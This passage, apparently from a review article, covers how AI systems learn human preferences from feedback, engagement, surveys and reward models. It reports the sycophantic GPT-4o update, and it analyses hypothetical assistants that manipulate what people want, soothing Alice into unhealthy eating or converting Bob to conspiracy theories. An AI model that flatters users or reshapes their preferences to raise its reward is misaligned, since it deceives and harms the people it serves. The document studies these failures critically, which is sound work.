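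Let x be the conversation so far, y the chatbot's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the method calculates

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

The same model produces both probabilities, but for the first, the prompt also contains the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide. A negative Aᵢ means that the token looks worse given that message. Training makes tokens with a negative Aᵢ less likely and tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely. On average, this moves the original model's predictions towards those of the model that has seen the message.

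In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, and gives it 0.06 after seeing the objection, then Aᵢ for the comma is log(0.06 / 0.60), or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.77, its Aᵢ is about +0.1. The user objected to the answer as a whole, but each token gets its own correction, so training strongly discourages continuing after "YES" and leaves the "YES" almost unchanged.

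If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities should be nearly the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this with an example in which a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The values of Aᵢ were close to zero throughout the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from that exchange.

They trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback. The conversations provided about 50,000 answers with a follow-up. The table shows scores before and after training for three of the models. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and the hard prompts are mainly about maths and coding.

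| Model and data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, selected conversations | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

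Apart from Qwen3-4B's jump on AlpacaEval, the gains are modest. Kleine Buening and colleagues tuned the learning rate on that model, which may have helped it. The useful information in the conversations was in the users' replies, not in the chatbot's answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written the answers, and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

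### Why did one method help where the other didn't?

The two sets of results differ less than they first appear to. Self-distillation also worked best on everyday requests, and two of the four rows in the table show a fall on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, while Liu and colleagues used a harder test, whether a complaint adds anything to a stronger model's fresh answer.

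The methods probably matter too. When Liu and colleagues' program mistakes an ordinary message for a complaint, the model is still trained to imitate a whole new answer written in response to it. This must have happened often, because only 61% of the messages the program flagged in their hand-labelled conversations were feedback. The program also found only 36% of the feedback in those conversations. Self-distillation needs no such program during training, and an irrelevant message has little effect. But it relies on the model's ability to interpret complaints, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is why weaker models benefited less. All the models they trained are newer than Vicuna and Mistral.

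A third method, *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), did improve results on WildBench. It learns from complaints, which are more common than praise. In WildFeedback, about 12% of conversations contain clear dissatisfaction and 5% clear satisfaction. DRIFT takes an answer that a real user disliked and has the current model write a new one, taking the complaint into account. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the new answer to the disliked one. The model writes new answers in each round, so the preferred answers improve as the model does.

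After two rounds of training on all the dissatisfied conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for length, so longer answers may account for much of that improvement. A competing method, which used the answers that had satisfied users as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones, lowered the WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. Disliked answers are still useful examples of what to avoid, but the satisfying answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and may well be worse than what a newer model would write.

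DRIFT never checks that the new answer is better than the old one. It also differs from Liu and colleagues' method in several ways, including the models, the selection of complaints and the use of the disliked answer in training, so we can't tell which difference explains the better result.

### When people don't react

All these methods learn only from people who react, which can badly distort their estimates of what people like. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's answers both in coding and in casual chat. They copy half of the coding answers they like, because they need to paste the code somewhere, but only 5% of the chat answers they like. So they copy 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of coding answers and 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of chat answers. A system that treats copying as approval and everything else as disapproval will rate its coding answers as ten times as popular as its chat answers, and training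 might push it to answer casual questions with code.

The correction is simple if we know how often people copy an answer that they like:

share liked = share copied / copying rate

This gives 0.30 / 0.5 = 60% for coding and 0.03 / 0.05 = 60% for chat. But when the copying rate is low, a small error in the assumed rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate in chat is 5% and the designer believes it is 4%, the estimate rises to 75%.

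Usually nobody knows the copying rate. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that estimates it together with the preferences. The method divides answers into four groups, according to whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act. It assumes that users copy an answer only when both are true, so the other three groups look identical in the logs.

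The method uses two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability L that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability A that the user is inclined to act. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

P(liked | not copied) = L · (1 − A) / (1 − L · A)

With the numbers above, this is 0.30 / 0.70 = 43% for coding and 0.57 / 0.97 = 59% for chat. So the program counts an uncopied chat answer as 59% liked and 41% disliked, rather than as a failure. It trains both networks on these fractions and then recalculates them.

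Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. That is a strong assumption, because the probabilities come from the same two networks. Suppose the program starts by wrongly estimating that chat users like 6% of answers and copy half of those. This also predicts that they copy 3% of all answers. By the formula, users then liked 3.1% of the uncopied answers, and adding the copied ones gives 6% again, so training doesn't correct the estimate. This is another case of partial identifiability, since the logs determine only the product of L and A. To separate them, the program has to rely on how copying varies between answers and on which patterns the networks learn easily.

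The method also assumes that, for any given answer, people who like it are as inclined to act as people who don't. And it assumes that copying an answer always means approval, although people also copy an answer by accident, or to show a colleague how bad it is.

On three datasets, ImplicitRM predicted people's preferences better than 15 other methods, as measured by R², the share of variation in the true labels that a model accounts for. On UltraFeedback, it reached 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the next-best method and 0.15 for treating every missing reaction as dislike. A chatbot trained on ImplicitRM's rewards was also safer. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, compared with 0.84 when every missing reaction counted as dislike.

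However, these datasets contained explicit ratings, and Wang and colleagues simulated missing reactions by hiding some of the positive ones at random. Random hiding doesn't recreate the contrast between coding and chat, where the chance of a reaction depends on the kind of request. A company could measure the copying rate directly by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer. It couldn't rely on the thumbs-up button for this, because according to *DRIFT* only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and those who do often have extreme opinions.

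### Learning one person's preferences

Pooling everyone's complaints assumes that people want roughly the same thing. If one user keeps asking for shorter answers and another for more detail, their complaints may cancel out. Several groups therefore learn from one person's history at a time.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn a user's past requests for changes into a steering vector. For each past conversation, they record the activations during the first answer and during a later answer that followed the user's feedback. They subtract one from the other and average the differences over all S conversations:

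v = (1 / S) · Σ (h after feedback − h first answer)

When the user asks something new, the program adds a multiple of v to the activations. Averaging is meant to cancel what is particular to one conversation and keep what the user asks for repeatedly. Suppose one activation reflects brevity and changes by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in three conversations, while another reflects the topic and changes by 0.9, −0.7 and −0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so v reflects the user's wish for brevity but not the topics.

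The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, who each had 60 conversations with the chatbot. Another language model, given the same user profile, then judged answers on new topics. With an 8-billion-parameter model, steering raised the average Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, from 1,364 to 1,605. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Reversing the vector made the answers much worse.

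Much of this improvement may have come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, rather than changes specific to each user. For five of the users, the researchers also tried other users' vectors, and the user's own vector was better by only 32 to 72 points. The users' profiles came from LinkedIn and listed jobs and qualifications, not preferences about answers. A language model inferred the "preferences" from what someone with that career might want, and another language model judged whether the chatbot had met them.

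A single vector also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as wanting short emails but detailed proofs. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores preferences as written notes with conditions, such as showing every step when solving algebra problems. For each new request, the program retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. It then uses the user's next message to learn which kinds of note are useful to that user. Words like "incorrect" or "redo" count against the notes it has just used, and words like "thanks" or "continue" count in their favour. If the user changes the subject, the message counts for less.

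A complaint might be about something other than the notes, such as a mistake in the chatbot's algebra. If the program had retrieved a relevant note and the user still complained, it treats the note as probably not the problem and learns little from the complaint. Without this precaution, its record of the user's preferences drifted badly. With simulated users, the complete system solved about as many maths and coding problems as a strong alternative that wrote a summary after each session, but it required less effort from the user. This is a reasonable result, because remembering preferences mostly saves people from repeating themselves.

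Kleine Buening and colleagues also used self-distillation to adapt a model to one simulated user, who liked brief, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge model rated the adapted model's answers above the original's in over 85% of cases. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted again. The researchers warn that a user could weaken a model's safety training through the same process, since the method doesn't distinguish reasonable complaints from attempts at manipulation. With written notes, people can at least read and delete what the system has recorded about them.

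### Preferences that nobody states

People don't complain about problems they don't notice or have no chance to object to, but they may still reveal what they want in writing intended for someone else. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reviews, blogs and forum posts to learn these preferences. A language model reads a post and writes a question that the post would answer. The chatbot produces several answers, and a reward model scores them using the original post as a reference. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

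With 60,000 texts, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 17.1% to 35.9%. The same training reached 26.6% with questions from a standard preference dataset and no posts for reference. Tan and colleagues also found that the reward model agreed with GPT-4 more often when it was given the post. Performance on maths and programming improved little, which they attribute partly to a shortage of suitable posts.

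The method treats what a writer chose to say as evidence of what a reader would want to know. That seems fair for a book review, and training on book reviews did produce better answers about books. But the texts also included encyclopaedia material and computer code, so some of the benefit may have come from having a good reference answer rather than from anyone's preferences.

Li and colleagues try to infer what lies behind a stated preference, such as a user's wish not to share their real-time location. They had language models write 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a request, then reason about what the person might really want and what could go wrong. They trained another model to criticise each step of this reasoning before scoring it, and trained a chatbot on the criticisms and scores.

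On 300 test cases, the chatbot's main accuracy score rose from 23.0% to 84.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.3%, about four cases fewer, so the criticisms added little on this measure. People who rated the chatbots over ten turns of conversation gave this one an average of 3.92 out of 5 and the next best 3.86.

Language models wrote the preferences and also judged the reasons for them, so a high score on the test cases mainly shows that the chatbot makes the same inferences as other language models. These inferences are probably right for many people, but someone who doesn't want to share their location with their family may just be planning a surprise visit and have no general concern about privacy.

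## When do people's actions depart from what they want?

Someone can watch short videos until one in the morning and say the next day that they wish they had gone to bed earlier. A system that learns from the viewing will infer that this person wants more videos, while one that learns from the complaint will infer that they want fewer. Designers can't separate what people want from how they choose using behaviour alone, so they have to decide which kind of evidence to trust for each purpose.

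### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choices. A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked. A considered preference is what they would want after careful thought, with full information, enough time and no pressure. All three might differ for someone who eats cake and regrets it the next morning, but who might decide on reflection that cake at weekends is fine.

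Revealed preferences are good evidence of what people will do in similar circumstances. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers of recommender systems have largely stopped relying on people's ratings because ratings are worse at predicting behaviour. This is a good reason to drop ratings only if the aim is to predict behaviour.

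Stated preferences are better evidence of what people approve of, and they can cover options that people have never had the chance to choose. But people don't always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

Considered preferences seem the best guide to helping someone, but nobody can observe them directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Even those decisions may rest on a mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a person who smokes only because they believe it has almost no effect on their health. Their words and actions agree, but both would change if they knew the facts.

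The definition of a considered preference is also open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues point out that trusting calm reflection over strong feeling is itself a preference, and that some people may feel their true wishes emerge in emotional moments. They use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to have a prejudice.

### Impulse, reflection and longer sessions

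*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2). If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app.

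Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective side, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive side takes the next item with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

net value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

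The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the person wants. The second covers the items they view afterwards on impulse, each of which gives them nothing and lowers the net value by W. If the net value would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
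| Stays interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot distinguish the second row from the third, but the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Visits are longest just before the user quits, at 7.5 items, when the user gets no more from the app than from staying away.

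Moreish content isn't always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, the user does best when p is 0.5 and gains 3.5 from each visit. As p rises further, visits keep getting longer but the user gains less from each one. When p reaches about 0.86, the user views 10.9 items per visit and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that only wants to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from treating engagement as a sign of what people want, not from pursuing advertising revenue. They also assume that people know what a visit is worth to them and can always stay away, which may not be true of someone who opens an app out of habit. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is another normative assumption.

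### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in this ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

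Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so engagement was a misleading measure of how much users valued these political tweets.

The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its selection also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers reported feeling happier with the algorithm's tweets, as the researchers had expected, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, when the researchers had expected the opposite.

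Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each user's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People's bias towards their own side therefore seems to be partly deliberate, and asking them what they want won't remove it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostile content and didn't favour the reader's own side more than the other feeds did.

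The study covered only one moment in each user's feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The small pool of tweets also limited the third feed, because the algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement. The pool may not have included any polite tweets from political opponents for users who would have liked them.

### The GPT-4o update

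Chatbots can have a similar problem if developers train them on what users like in the moment. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

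OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up is an explicit rating, but it shows only that someone liked one answer at one moment. A person who is angry with a friend may well like an answer that takes their side, even if it leads them to send a message they later regret.

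OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and training can turn a slight bias of this kind into a strong one, as Shapira and colleagues explain. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up button.

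The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their results with those of users on the old one. The users seemed to like the new model, but the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was likely to miss sycophancy too. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

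OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure this.

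### When the system changes the person

Long-term satisfaction can also be a misleading goal, because a system can raise it by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so it helps her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

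To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues give a person a different reward function for each state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The system's total score is then

Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)

summed over every step, where action a leads from situation s to situation s′. The designer has to decide which θ to use. It could be the person's state of mind at the start, at each step or at the end.

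In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially gives each such action a score of −100, but once he believes the theories, he gives it +100. Doing nothing scores 0, and the system acts ten times.

| Whose judgement counts | Showing conspiracy theories every time | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
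| Bob's at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that uses Bob's judgement at each step or at the end will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble a system that uses his judgement at each step, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to using his judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Both comparisons simplify how companies train these systems.

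Relying on Bob's initial judgement protects him here, but it can also trap people in their old views. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and if he changed his mind, it would try to change it back. Relying on initial judgement can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him there.

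Shortening how far ahead the system plans is only a partial solution. It prevents slow manipulation and gives the system less time to benefit from changing someone. But a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the loss of the user's trust that planning further ahead would reveal.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and found serious problems with all of them. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every reward function the person might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out every other action the system could take in his case. The same numbers could describe a child who hates practising the piano and is later glad that a teacher insisted. Most people would judge that case differently, so we can't tell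 from the numbers alone which kinds of influence are acceptable.

People can care about how their preferences change, too. Franklin and colleagues call these wishes "preference-change preferences". Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by learning about it, but not through subliminal messages. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their model, which doesn't let a person directly score the change from one reward function to another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences can't show whether a system respects their agency or has shaped what they want.

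### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that designers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. One reason is that a preference doesn't include why someone holds it, so a ranking of routes around laptops didn't help with the handwritten letter.

People also sometimes have no preference between their options. The paper gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to rank the two, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one country should decide the choice, but it may well not. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it can't represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

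Preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. People living under oppression may stop wanting what they can't have, and a system that satisfies their remaining wishes would do little to help them. Other preferences are unacceptable because satisfying them would harm someone else. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and argues that methods for training language models wrongly treat people's preferences, and the values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

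*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should follow the norms for its role, as a teacher or a doctor does, instead of aiming to satisfy people's preferences. Under those norms, a general-purpose assistant wouldn't presume to know what someone wants. If a choice was hard, it would help the person understand the options without pretending that one was clearly better. It might put their lasting values above a passing request, but it would let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also refuse to harm other people.

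According to the paper, when developers ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one the rater would personally enjoy. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, which is what the developers are trying to learn.

This explains what was wrong with GPT-4o's flattery better than an account based on preferences alone, because a good assistant wouldn't have flattered users even if many of them liked it. But someone still has to decide what a good assistant does, and the paper leaves this to negotiation among everyone affected. The assistant also has to learn what each user wants before it can help them. And a rule against manipulation requires distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence, which Carroll and colleagues couldn't do from their numbers.

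### The case for better preference data

One reply is that the problem is the data, not the target. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. Under this definition, Alice's request for fast food, her concern for her health and her wish not to be talked out of it are all preferences. A system that had learned all three would have good reason not to soothe her worries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself accepts that when people's preferences change only because they learn more, a system could aim at what they would want if better informed.

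To work out informed preferences, a system needs to know why people want things. De Font-Reaulx suggests that it could infer some values from others, because people want many things only as a means to something else. The value of an outcome is then

value = value for its own sake + Σ (effect on other outcomes the person cares about)

For example, suppose Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she learned that the vaccine didn't work, its value to her would fall to 0.

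In the same way, a system could work out that the smoker would want to stop if they knew the risks. It could also predict wishes that people have never had a chance to show. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met the French president's cousin but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. This proposal hasn't been tested, and it leaves open whether a system should act on what the smoker wants now or what they would want if they knew the risks.

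Direct questions can help too. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends asking people to compare options, rather than just imitating their choices, and applying consistency rules that most people accept. If someone prefers a train to a bus and a bus to a plane, the system can infer that they prefer the train to the plane. Comparing every pair among ten options takes 45 questions, but this rule cuts the number needed by about half.

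Better data would probably be enough to show what the smoker and the person who stays up watching videos want, because each has a more settled wish that a few good questions could uncover. It would help less with Bob, because he could give clear, consistent and carefully considered answers both before and after his conversion, and the earlier answers would still contradict the later ones.

### Asking users in practice

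Several companies have tried adding survey answers to their ranking systems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for Facebook's short-video feed that learns from people's answers to a survey. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that the survey appears in the feed at random and asks people to rate, on a five-point scale, "How well does this video match your interests?"

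Meta reports that the model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that 63.2% of the videos it identified as interesting did interest users, compared with 48.3% for the usual signals. But a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep them up too late, so the survey question covers only part of what people want.

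*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the main traffic of a short-video platform. Adding questionnaire answers to the ranking model increased both watch time and the satisfaction users reported in questionnaires. Some improvement in reported satisfaction is unsurprising, since the model learned from the same kind of answers. The rise in watch time is more surprising and suggests that a platform doesn't always have to choose between engagement and satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the platform may have found content that appeals to both the impulsive and the deliberative sides of its users.

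Survey answers are scarce, however, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) therefore treats watch time and other reactions as noisy evidence of a hidden level of interest. People may spend longer on a video simply because it is longer, so the method first accounts for the video's length, the viewing situation and the person's general habits.

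*MTRec* (2025) also tries to infer hidden satisfaction, because people often click on videos that disappoint them. On a platform with tens of millions of daily users, it raised average viewing time by about 7%. The paper takes this as proof of better recommendations, but recommending videos that are harder to stop watching could have had the same effect.

Milli and colleagues describe another approach, which uses return visits to estimate whether recommendations serve people's more reflective preferences. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which impulse can prolong a visit but only reflective preferences can start one. Return visits are weaker evidence if people open the app out of habit. They also take time to observe, so a seven-day test could easily end before a dissatisfied user quits.

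## How can a learned representation be checked before anything relies on it?

Developers usually check a reward function by holding back some of their data, training on the rest, and counting how often the reward function predicts the choices in the held-back part. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples. It doesn't catch a mistake that fits the training and held-back data equally well, and such mistakes are common because both sets come from the same source.

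Suppose a robot has to put the coffee down on a coaster. Its representation φ records the cup's position along the table as x, the number of centimetres from the coaster. Positions on the laptop's side are positive, and positions on the other side are negative, down to the table's edge at −30. The owner cares about the distance |x|, whichever side the cup is on. But every route in the data starts near the laptop and stops at or before the coaster, so x and |x| are always the same number. The robot learns to score a position as −x and predicts every held-out choice correctly. (The feeding robot made the same mistake with its spoon.)

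*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that held-out accuracy can't guarantee good behaviour, because optimisation leads to situations unlike those in the data.

Held-out accuracy is also a poor way to choose between reward functions. Tien and colleagues found that some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several learning methods on 12 simulated control tasks. The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on their reward functions performed about equally well.

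One reason is that some errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that an error can even help. In the simplest version of their model, the rate at which training promotes an answer is

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 39% of the time, a mediocre one 60% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.31. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.007 for the excellent one. Training therefore mostly makes the chatbot mediocre, and it can stay that way for a very long time. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer becomes more likely, so the error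 helps training. Because ranking errors differ in their effects, Shang and colleagues weighted each one by how much harm it would do in training. This weighted measure usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A high average accuracy can also hide consistent errors about a minority of people. If one owner in ten minds about the rug, a reward function that is always right about the other nine and always wrong about the tenth is 90% accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that averages can also hide errors about minorities of raters and particular kinds of prompt.

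### Looking at the data first

Before testing a model, designers can look at what its training data could have taught it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this for datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. They call a preference measurable if it concerns a feature that differs between the answers, and expressed if the feature predicts which answer people chose. In the coaster data, a preference about going past the coaster isn't measurable, because none of the routes go past it.

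Their method turns each answer into a long list of numbers and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then compresses this difference into 32 numbers and tries to reconstruct the difference from them. Only about four of the 32 are non-zero for a typical pair, so each tends to represent one recognisable contrast, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A language model then describes each contrast in words, based on pairs where its number is large. The researchers keep a description only if it also fits new pairs.

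To find the expressed preferences, they fit

P(first answer chosen) = σ(a + b · z + c · difference in length)

where z is one of the 32 numbers, σ turns any number into a probability, and b measures how strongly the feature predicts people's choices among answers of equal length. The table gives some of the results as changes in how often an answer wins.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
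|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and contentious topics | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, also about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
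| Reddit posts | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Preferences often conflict across the seven datasets studied. Jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the two may be training on contradictory preferences. The datasets also differ in what they can measure. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, and these answers differed more in content.

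The result about sustainability shows why someone should read the examples too. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and they seem to have rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with the question. A reward model might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

The sparse features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.766 for a trained reward model. They capture much, but not all, of what is predictable. They also matched the raters' own explanations in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. However, the features correlate with choices and may not be the reasons for them. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because their text representations probably don't record correctness.

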